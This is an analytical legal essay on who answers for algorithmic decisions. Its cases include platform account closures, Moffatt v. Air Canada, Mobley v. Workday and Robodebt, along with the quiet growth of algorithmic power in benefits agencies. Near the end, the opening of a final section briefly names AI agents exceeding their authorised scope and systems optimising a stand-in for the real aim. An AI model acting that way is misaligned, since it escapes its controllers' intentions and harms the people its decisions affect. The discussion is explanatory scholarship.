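The EU's Digital Services Act, a regulation on online intermediaries, makes several of these duties law. Under Article 14, providers must enforce their terms proportionately and with regard to users' fundamental rights. Article 17 requires hosting services to give a statement of reasons when they remove content or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground and whether the provider used automated means.

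Under Article 20, users of online platforms then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are mostly exempt.

A complaints system can be of little use to the people who complain. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the Digital Services Act.

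The courier would have trouble using these rules. Article 17 covers restrictions that a provider imposes because of information the user supplied, such as a post or a listing. A fraud score based on her movements doesn't fit that description well. The company could also argue that it sells deliveries and isn't an intermediary, since the EU's highest court held in 2017 that Uber's ride service was a transport service.

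### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted separate rules for platform workers in 2024. The Platform Work Directive presumes that a platform employs someone if the facts indicate control and direction, but the platform may try to prove otherwise. Most of the directive's rules on automated management also protect the self-employed.

Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 entitles the worker to written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. The directive also bans platforms from using certain data, including data about a worker's emotional state and private conversations.

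These provisions have no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, unlike the GDPR's Article 22, which the Dutch authority applied when it fined Uber in August 2026 for automated suspensions. But a directive doesn't bind private companies until it passes into national law, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to do this. If the courier's country misses the deadline, she generally can't invoke the directive against the platform. She could ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with it, or sue the state for her losses.

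### China's recommendation-algorithm rules

China regulates the same power through administrative rules. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover systems that schedule work as well as ones that rank content. Article 20 requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay, working time, rewards and penalties. Platforms must also provide a channel for complaints. Unlike the European directive, the provisions don't require a human to decide whether to close an account.

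They build on guidance that central government departments, the Supreme People's Court and the national trade union federation issued in 2021. Under that guidance, according to 田, officials were to press companies to revise their rules on joining and leaving a platform. Shanghai went further in 2022 and prohibited platforms from using the "strictest algorithm", one that keeps raising requirements to match the fastest work, as a performance standard.

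Enforcement in China relies heavily on campaigns. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies ran a campaign against common abuses of algorithms. They told delivery platforms to stop shortening delivery times in ways that caused accidents and traffic violations, and to publish how they estimated times and calculated fees. A campaign can change conditions for millions of couriers faster than litigation can, but it does not give an individual courier a ruling on her own account.

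### The courier's closed account

The classifications lead to quite different claims for the courier:

| Classification | What she could seek | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Private power of the operator (陈) | An explanation and a way out of the automated decision | The gatekeeper and antitrust remedies protect businesses and markets |
| Employer's right to manage labour (田) | Notice, reasons, a hearing, and a ruling that the closure is void | She must first prove an employment relationship |
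| Third domain (周 and 黄) | "Intermediate rights" | No court has a settled list of them |
| Power that needs democratic authority (Lazar) | A say in what counts as fraud | It guides legislators and gives her no claim in court |
| Power that needs constitutional delegation (Mei and Broyde) | Approval of the system by a representative body | She must show that the platform exercises public power |

A worker whose account is closed gains the most from being classified as an employee, but she might spend years litigating her status before a judge looked at the location data in her case. The Platform Work Directive largely avoids this delay by attaching duties to the closure of an account, whatever the worker's legal status. Legislators can do the same for tenants or small traders without first deciding whether platforms are public, private or something in between.

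The directive protects the courier less well against the cut-off itself. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about substantial changes to automated systems, but this duty covers only people with an employment relationship. If the courier is self-employed, she can contest her own score, but the company can still lower the cut-off for everyone.

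## Who answers for what the system does

A courier who contests her fraud score may find that the delivery company bought the scoring software from a supplier. The company can say it relied on the supplier's expertise, and the supplier can say it only sold a product. Attribution determines which of them she can sue. Courts and scholars have proposed four ways to attribute what the software does: the software is a tool of whoever uses it, its supplier is the user's agent, the software is a legal person that answers for itself, or officials and systems share authority.

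### The system as its user's tool

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt applied within a week of booking the first flight. Air Canada refused the claim, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

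Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada's argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies ordinarily answer for what their staff tell customers.

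The tool model does not make a company liable for every error its software makes. Rivers decided the case under negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, but an airline that could show it had regularly tested its chatbot against its fare rules might have a defence. The passenger would then bear the loss. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer. The same reasoning could cover an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, though it would be harder to settle what counts as reasonable care.

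Public agencies also answer for their tools, as the court held in the humanities grants case about DOGE's use of ChatGPT. But someone who relies on an agency's wrong advice may still be unable to recover the money they lose. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and a government employee gave him out-of-date advice. He followed it and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court ruled against him because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. The same rule would probably block an American claimant misled by a benefits agency's chatbot.

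### The vendor as the deployer's agent

Under the tool model, the organization that uses the software is responsible for what it does, even though that organization may know little about how it works. Derek Mobley instead sued the vendor, Workday. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that he was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

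American employment law prohibits discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds candidates for employers. But she also noted that the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so Workday could itself be liable as an employer if its customers had handed it their traditional task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview.

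"Agent" can also mean an AI agent, but in *Mobley* it refers to the company, Workday. Workday's customers delegated a task to it, and it uses software to perform that task. Lin focused on the task rather than the method. She cited a 1982 case in which a benefits administrator was liable for calculating pensions from mortality tables that favoured men. She reasoned that it should make no difference if the administrator had instead sold the employer a program that did the same calculations. Her order occasionally confuses the point by referring to "an automated agent", but only the company can pay damages.

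Some vendors are not agents under this test. The employment law firm Seyfarth quotes a passage in which Lin contrasts Workday with spreadsheet and email programs, to which employers delegate no responsibility. An employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet still does the screening. Many products will fall in between, such as software that ranks applicants by criteria the employer chose but learns from past hires how to weight them.

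Lin's use of "agent" also departs from ordinary agency law, in which an agent acts under the principal's control. She noted that Workday's customers were not alleged to control it tightly, and treated this as a reason to hold the vendor liable as well. At the hearing she described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer who knew nothing of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agent liability, it seemed, nobody would be. The employer might still be liable for disparate impact, which means using a practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intention. But this would not fully close the gap Lin identified, because under the main federal statute a worker can't recover compensatory or punitive damages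 for disparate impact.

The 2024 order decided only that Mobley could continue his lawsuit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. On 16 May 2025, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025), she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which allowed Mobley to notify other applicants and invite them to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40, regardless of how much weight particular employers give its recommendations. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the legal classification of a credit score depended on how closely the lender followed it.

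The later rulings are mostly procedural. Bussing sums up the effect of a 6 March 2026 order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday had also argued that the federal age discrimination statute allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this, but HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the statute the same way as Workday, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

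Her order of 22 June 2026 matters more for deciding who is responsible. The plaintiffs had added claims under California's employment discrimination law, and Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she followed a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling, under which an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. An applicant could therefore sue the company whose software rejected them without first proving a case against each employer.

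She would still have to prove that the software discriminates. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs access to Workday's bias-testing data, holding that attorney-client privilege protects it because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The case was still pending in August 2026, when Workday told The Spokesman-Review that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

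### The system as a legal person

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots, which asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A more radical option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution did not bind the Commission.

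Allowing people to sue a robot would have precedents in law. A company has no mind, yet it can own property, make contracts and appear in court because this arrangement is useful. In maritime law, a claimant can bring an action against a ship and have it sold to pay the debt. If one firm builds a robot, another trains it and a third runs it, an injured person might prefer to sue the robot and leave the firms to argue about which of them was at fault.

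But a ship is worth money, while software usually owns nothing, so somebody would have to pay into a fund for it. If the manufacturer pays, the legislature could instead require it to carry insurance, without creating a new legal person. If the fund also limits what the manufacturer and the owner can lose, they have less reason to be careful. The prospect of paying damages doesn't make software more careful either, unless someone designs it to respond to that prospect.

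More than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields opposed electronic personality in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. They also rejected the analogy with companies, because human beings represent and direct a company.

The Commission never proposed the new status. An expert group advising it concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, since existing people and organizations could bear the liability. In October 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU turned to product liability instead. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for certain damage caused by defects in products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, so it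 would not help someone whose only loss is a refused benefit. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Trust as entrustment

In *算法信任的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust"), Huang Weiwen (2025) treats an algorithm as something people can trust without making it a legal person. Huang describes this trust as a special relation of entrustment between provider and user. The user entrusts the provider with a task, and the provider must respond to the user's purpose in having it done.

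The relation requires that the system be able to achieve the user's goal, that it act for the sake of that goal, and that the user have a reasonable way of knowing both. Huang argues that the law should protect these three elements rather than people's feeling of trust, which a provider could produce by hiding bad news. A good record isn't enough, because it doesn't show whose interests the system serves. Literal obedience isn't enough either. A care robot told to keep a patient with Alzheimer's disease indoors should still help the patient leave if there is a fire.

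This resembles the law on trustees, who must act for someone else's benefit. It suits a person who chooses a financial adviser's software, but it is harder to apply to a benefits claimant, because Huang also holds that trust requires choice. People who drink tap water or take the bus may merely be relying on them rather than trusting them. The agency, not the claimant, chose the fraud score, so the entrustment seems to be between the agency and its supplier.

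It is also unclear whom a user could sue. Huang says that the provider is, for now, a human-machine system that includes designers, programmers, operators, auditors and even data subjects, the people whose data it uses. A user who is a data subject would therefore be part of the system she wants to sue. *The Legal Status and Regulating Pathway of Algorithms in Private Law*, another Chinese article, offers a simpler rule for transactions made through an algorithm: if a flaw in the algorithm causes a loss, the user can claim against the service provider for breach of contract or in tort.

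### Authority shared between officials and systems

Anca-Monica Ardeleanu of the University of Bucharest argues that officials now share some of their authority with the system, at least in public administration. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), her theory is that European administrative law assumes that public officials and authorities make decisions. She finds this assumption increasingly hard to maintain when algorithms decide who gets social services and identify tax fraud. But an algorithm has no legal standing, so it cannot hold the authority either, which leaves a hybrid of human and algorithmic authority.

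She distinguishes human, hybrid and algorithmic models of authority by how much algorithmic systems shape the decision. A caseworker who reads every claim without a score would fit the human model. The agency that flags 2 per cent of claims for caseworkers to review looks like a hybrid. Software that refuses claims by itself would be algorithmic.

Her framework has four dimensions: legal, epistemic, discretionary and accountability. Applied to a flagged claim, they give different answers about who is in charge:

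- **Legal:** the agency has the power to refuse the claim.
- **Epistemic:** the suspicion of fraud comes from the score, which rests on a pattern the caseworker cannot inspect.
- **Discretionary:** whoever set the 2 per cent cut-off chose how much suspicion justifies an investigation, and the caseworker chooses only what to do next.
- **Accountability:** the agency has to defend the refusal, although perhaps only the software company can explain the score.

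Ardeleanu argues mainly that legal competence stays with officials while algorithms increasingly shape what those officials know and how they use their discretion. The caseworker's signature still proves that someone with the power to refuse the claim did so, but it is much weaker evidence that the caseworker formed an independent view. Under the rule against sub-delegation, a court must find either that the official exercised the judgment or that the act is invalid. Ardeleanu's hybrid also describes the common case in which an official exercised some judgment, but on material somebody else had selected.

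The danger of shared authority is that each party can disclaim it. SCHUFA said that its customers made the decisions, and Workday says the same of employers. A customer can reply that it relied on the vendor's expertise. If vendor and customer each answered only for its own share, a claimant would have to prove how much of a refusal came from the score and how much from the caseworker, which she could hardly ever do.

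Sharing authority doesn't have to let anyone escape responsibility. When two careless drivers cause a crash, courts in many countries let an injured passenger recover the whole loss from either driver and leave the drivers to divide the cost between themselves. Ardeleanu's theory also leaves legal competence with officials, so an agency that accepts it can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. SCHUFA and Workday made their excuses without any theory of shared authority, so the theory can hardly be the cause of the problem.

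The word "authority" is a more serious weakness, because a score has no legal authority even when it has a great deal of practical power over a claim. It is accurate to say that officials share power with the system, but saying that they share authority gives a government lawyer an argument that the law does not currently support.

Perhaps no new theory is needed. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based Automation* that automated systems can be made to fit the existing principles of EU public law, provided each system's legal basis specifies in some detail what the system will be able to do. Ardeleanu's dimensions could still help a judge decide what to examine.

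### A refused claim under each model

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud score treats frequent changes of address as a warning sign. A woman who left a violent partner has moved three times in a year. The system flags her claim, and a caseworker refuses it.

If the score is a tool, the person who was refused sues the agency and asks the court to set the refusal aside. The agency cannot defend itself by blaming the software. She does not need to know that a software company was involved, because any claim against the company is for the agency to bring.

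If the software company is the agency's agent, she can sue the company as well. The "any agent" clause in *Mobley* belongs to employment law, so she would need another legal basis. In the United States she might rely on *West v. Atkins* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under a state contract was exercising state power. A court might order the company to pay damages or change the score. But the company cannot grant her the benefit, so she would still need the agency in the case.

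If the score were a legal person, she would sue the score. Someone would have to appoint a lawyer for it and put money in a fund to pay claims against it. She might receive compensation from the fund, but the agency's refusal would still stand unless she challenged that too.

Under Ardeleanu's theory the defendant is again the agency, because it keeps the legal power to refuse, but the court would examine different questions. The caseworker may write only that the woman's address could not be confirmed. A judge who took the epistemic and discretionary dimensions seriously would also ask why moving house counts as a sign of fraud, who chose the cut-off, and whether anyone had tested the score on people who move for reasons like hers. If the software company ran those tests through its lawyers, it may try to keep the results from her, as Workday did with its own.

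## How algorithmic power grows without anyone granting it

Implicit expansion occurs, for example, when a benefits agency buys a fraud score and far more comes to depend on it, although the agency's statute has not changed and caseworkers still sign every refusal. A woman who loses a benefit because she has moved house three times might ask when moving house began to count against her, and the agency may be unable to give a date.

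Algorithmic power has expanded implicitly if a system's outputs determine more at a later date than at an earlier one, while the law authorises no more than before. This alone does not make the growth unlawful.

### Function creep, legislation and implied powers

The nearest established term is function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like more of the same, but the system ends up doing a different kind of job without the debate that such a change deserves. Koops adds that the term is pejorative and that people use it to demand that debate.

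Function creep and implicit expansion can occur separately. Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database, began operating in 2003 to establish which country should handle an asylum application. A 2013 regulation opened it to police investigating serious crime. Critics call this function creep, but the legislature granted the new power openly. Conversely, when caseworkers stop questioning a fraud score, its purpose is still to flag suspicious claims, but it determines the outcome of many more of them.

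An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that definitions like Koops's attribute creep to a system's technical properties, and that writers regularly treat creep as an exception. The essay argues that creep is how algorithmic systems work, for political as well as technical reasons. This is plausible for scores and databases, which are easy to reuse. But a court still needs a baseline to tell a permitted use from a breach. Koops's "proper activity" provides one, which for an agency is the system's mandate.

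Open legislation is different because people can see it and vote against those who passed it. For example, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organizations automate more decisions than before, under published conditions.

Implied powers are harder to separate from implicit expansion. A public body may generally do things that are reasonably incidental to its functions, even if no statute mentions them. In *McCarthy & Stone v Richmond* (1991), a London council charged developers £25 for informal advice before they applied for planning permission. The House of Lords accepted that the council could give the advice, because it helped with the council's planning work, but held that charging for it needed statutory authority. Software that sorts the benefits agency's claims is probably incidental in the same way as the advice, but it stops being incidental if it comes to decide them.

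### How a score comes to decide more

Algorithmic power grows most easily when officials reuse an existing system for a new purpose. Once the agency has a score for every claimant, the housing department can use it to choose which tenants to inspect, and a score that the agency tested for benefit fraud begins to affect who keeps a flat. A cruder case occurred in China in June 2022, when customers of several rural banks in Henan that had frozen their deposits were travelling to Zhengzhou to demand their money. Officials there turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red. The codes existed to contain Covid-19, and a red code kept its holder off public transport. The officials needed no new law or software to do this, though it was a conspicuous abuse and the city punished five officials for it.

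Advice can also become the default. At first the caseworker reads the file and then looks at the score. Later, the screen is set to open with "refuse" already selected, to save time. Refusing takes one click, while clearing a claim takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025) describes a general shift from officials working out solutions themselves to reviewing recommendations. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) counts some of this as "imperfect delegation", in which people rely on a tool out of complacency or automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output) when they would not use it if they were aware of those influences. That account leaves out the caseworker who knowingly follows the default because she has sixty files to finish by five o'clock, and a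 training course on bias won't change her decision.

A decision process can lose a human step even though a person is still involved. Suppose caseworkers used to telephone claimants before refusing them. The statute doesn't require the call, so a manager can drop it, but the call let a claimant explain that she had moved to escape a violent partner. Without it, the caseworker still signs the refusal but knows less about the claimant.

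If the agency flags the highest 2 per cent of scores, the share of claims flagged grows only if somebody changes that number. If it flags every score above 80, the number of flagged claims can double in a year when rents rise and more people move house, even though nobody has changed the threshold. Changes in the model can have the same effect.

Dependence on a supplier or a shared data platform then makes all of this hard to undo. After a few years, the staff who could assess a claim unaided have left, and the supplier charges for every change. The agency may switch the score off at any time, but it has no other way to process 100,000 claims. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that an institution loses its ability to govern the system at purchase, before anyone uses it, if it cannot test the supplier's claims or specify what it must be able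 to inspect.

### Three years at the benefits agency

The invented figures below illustrate how small changes combine. Between year one and year three, the agency lowers its cut-off and flags 5 per cent of claims instead of 2. The lower cut-off catches weaker cases, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. Over the same period, the agency also drops the telephone call and preselects "refuse".

| | Year one | Year three |
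|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged wrongly | 800 | 2,500 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 480 (60 per cent) | 250 (10 per cent) |
| Errors that stand | 320 | 2,250 |

About seven times as many errors go uncorrected in year three as at the start, with no change in the law. Three changes together produce this increase, and none comes close to explaining it alone. The agency flags 2.5 times as many claims, the share of flags that are wrong is 1.25 times as high (50 per cent against 40), and the share of errors that survive review is 2.25 times as high (90 per cent against 40). These multiply to 7.03. If reviewers had kept correcting 60 per cent of errors, 1,000 would have remained in year three, still about three times the original number.

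The agency's own statistics could look excellent. If reviewers uphold every correct flag, the agency stops 2,500 ineligible claims in year three, up from 1,200 in year one, and can truthfully report that detection has more than doubled. The share of refusals that are wrong has risen from 21 to 47 per cent, but the agency knows only about the errors that somebody finds. Recorded corrections have fallen from 480 to 250, which a manager could easily take as proof that the score is improving.

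### Where the power goes

In the invented agency, most of the changes happen inside one office. In *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* (2025), Wang Xixin, a law professor at Peking University, examines how digital systems move power between offices. When officials worked on paper, a file's route from desk to desk showed who had power over it, and a lawyer could compare that route with the statute. In digital administration, power follows the data. Wang calls this the "data control effect" (数据控制效应) and compares it to a valve that determines where water flows and how fast. He chose the word "effect" because no law confers this power. Whoever sets the access permissions, the data format or the algorithm's rules acquires it. Whoever pays for the system also acquires it, though less directly.

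The effect works in three directions. Power moves outward to private firms, a shift he calls spillover (溢出). Officials keep control of the general rules, while a company's technicians or software carry them out. Users may not notice that there is a decision to contest. For example, when a public data platform drops a service because policy has changed, they may see only a notice about a technical fault.

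He reports a Danish test for when this goes too far. If programmers cannot in practice settle any legal question while they build and run the system, the company is only supplying technology. If the authority can neither understand nor closely control how the system reaches decisions about citizens, it has transferred power and needs express authority in law. The benefits agency would probably fail this test if its supplier trained the score and nobody at the agency knew that changes of address affected it. Many agencies that buy learned scores could be in the same position.

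Power also moves up and down the hierarchy, which he calls convection (对流). A senior department writes its policy into an approval platform, and local offices have to follow the platform's steps. Roadside cameras that detect and record traffic violations have replaced staffed checkpoints and given central departments more control. Local officials who find a fault often have to refer it upwards, so a system that should have flattened the hierarchy can add to it. But power sometimes moves down instead, and enforcement ends up with bodies with no legal standing to enforce anything. He therefore rejects the general claim that digital systems centralise power.

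Crossover (交叉) happens between departments. When they share data, one department can act on matters that the law gave to another, and the bureau that runs the exchange gains influence over them all. He fears that powers fixed by law (权责法定) will become powers fixed by data (权责数定). For example, a population registry records moves so that the state knows where people live. Once the fraud score uses the registry, the woman who moved three times can lose a benefit by honestly reporting her new address.

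Most of this suggests where to look for such shifts. It does not establish how often they occur or how large they are, and several of the examples are other scholars' observations rather than measurements.

### Why better systems attract more power

Agencies may also delegate more decisions because their systems improve. Engin and colleagues describe an "accountability-capability paradox", an idea Engin and the statistician David Hand proposed in 2025. As a system becomes more capable, officials have less reason to second-guess it and face more pressure to delegate. But someone must still answer for each decision, and a system cannot do that, however capable it is. Engin and colleagues regard deferring to the system in such decisions as "delegation by another name".

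Human review becomes harder to justify as a system becomes more accurate. If four flags in ten are wrong, a caseworker who reads ten files will usually find several errors, and nobody will doubt that her work is useful. If the error rate falls to one in a hundred, she may read files for days without finding a mistake, and her manager will wonder why the agency pays for the review. But the claimant who is wrongly flagged needs her more than before, because everyone else has stopped checking.

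Their answer is a "non-delegable core" of decisions in which a human must take part, however good the system is. It covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgment that nobody can specify in advance. The strongest objection, in their view, is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than the bureaucracy it replaces, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this, but reply that good design improves what the system does without settling who is accountable for it.

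The reply is not quite enough, because the law can already hold an agency responsible for its software whether or not a human took part. The case for a human decider must rest on something more, such as a claimant's interest in having a person consider her circumstances. But if software wrongly refuses one claimant in a hundred and caseworkers wrongly refuse ten, insisting on caseworkers means that nine more claimants in every hundred are wrongly refused. Engin and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a state which declines to use a capable system also fails the public.

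### Robodebt

Engin and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as an illustration of the paradox, but its software appealed because it could handle a large volume of cases. It was too crude to win trust by performing well.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The department responsible had compared claimants' declared income with tax records since 1991, but a mismatch did not prove an overpayment, because the tax data covered a whole year. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how compliance officers investigated a mismatch. An officer would ask the person for payslips and, if that failed, generally wrote to the employer for payroll records. The officer could spread the annual figure evenly across the period only after trying every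 possible means of finding the person's actual fortnightly earnings. The department could investigate about 20,000 cases a year this way.

In July 2016, after pilots, the department launched an online system that removed the officer's inquiries. People had to find and enter their own pay records, some of them six years old, and nobody had warned them to keep their payslips. If they did not respond in time, the system averaged their annual income and calculated a debt. Some former claimants never received the first letter. The system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected 783,000 assessments in the first financial year, roughly 39 times the old number.

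Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this as A$500 over each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the system flags her for hiding income and calculates a debt.

In 2017 the Ombudsman's staff were satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department, because the method of calculation had not changed. They also noticed that the information going into it was "qualitatively different". The department was now routinely using a formula it had once kept for hopeless cases. The staff's conclusion was later rejected, but it shows how easily a careful reviewer can miss this kind of growth.

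The legal flaw was that an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not establish a debt. The government conceded this in a test case in November 2019, and in a later class action it admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated from averaged tax data. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

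The government refunded the debts it had collected and cancelled the rest. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million for interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. That averages A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants reported in The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The same article puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the court's figure for the debts themselves. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that payments to people who chose an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, twelve years after the online system started.

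In July 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging of this kind would conflict with the legislation, yet the proposal went to cabinet as needing no new law. Ministers announced Robodebt publicly in a budget, so the expansion of power was implicit only in that Parliament never granted it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislative change to be lawful.

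The human step in Robodebt mattered because the officer obtained payroll records, the evidence that the law required. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the Robodebt report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is a little too simple, because an officer who approved the same averages would have raised the same unlawful debts.

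The expansion did not need a learning system either. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission describing the software as "extremely rigid", with rules that stayed in place until a human changed them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits

A learning system played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, but how large a part is disputed. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority, which pays the benefits, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, many of them as fraudsters. It read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who could not document a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the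 government resigned the following month.

From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model that learned from past applications and scored new ones. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

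The model only selected applications for checking, which counts against Amnesty's view that the algorithm was close to the centre of the scandal. The model did not demand repayment or set the amount, and some of the worst cases did not begin with it. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and found it disproportionately harsh. Investigators had singled out the agency and then treated its customers as suspects. Without the model, the authority would probably still have ruined many parents, though not necessarily the same ones.

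The model may still have been important. A score that only selects files for checking has little power if the check ends in a request for a missing receipt, but under the all-or-nothing reading, being selected could cost a family a year's benefit. It is harder to establish how much nationality affected individual scores, because the model combined it with many other indicators.

### Tools that officials ignored and governments withdrew

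Scandals are a biased sample, because a tool that officials ignore seldom causes one. Some of the American disability examiners discussed earlier decided claims before filling in the software that was supposed to guide them. In 2011, Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Wang Xixin himself cites a study of police data specialists suggesting that in less centralized organizations, the people who run algorithms act more like colleagues offering advice than like leaders.

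Kentucky is a particularly difficult case for the idea that algorithmic power naturally grows, because judges there largely disregarded the score even though the legislature had given it a role. Their independence let them do so. A caseworker whose manager counts the files she closes has less freedom to disregard a score, so benefits agencies probably resemble Robodebt more than Kentucky.

Governments have also withdrawn systems. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a person's category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal held that rules on the data used for profiling belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation, and the government abolished the profiling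 a year later. In Britain, the Home Office had used a tool since 2015 to grade visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. It dropped the tool in August 2020, after campaigners went to court but before a judge ruled.

The agencies were slow to withdraw these systems, and each faced outside pressure to do so. The Polish and British systems had each run for about five years, and Robodebt for almost as long, counting its pilots.

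## How systems come to act outside their controllers' intentions

Robodebt's software did what its department wanted, and the fault lay in the plan. Systems can also depart from the plan in four main ways: the world changes while the model stays the same, the model changes after its controllers approve it, the system optimises a measurable stand-in for the real aim, or an AI agent exceeds its authorised scope.

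### When the world changes and the model does not

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the program, which nobody had altered, had started to raise false alarms.

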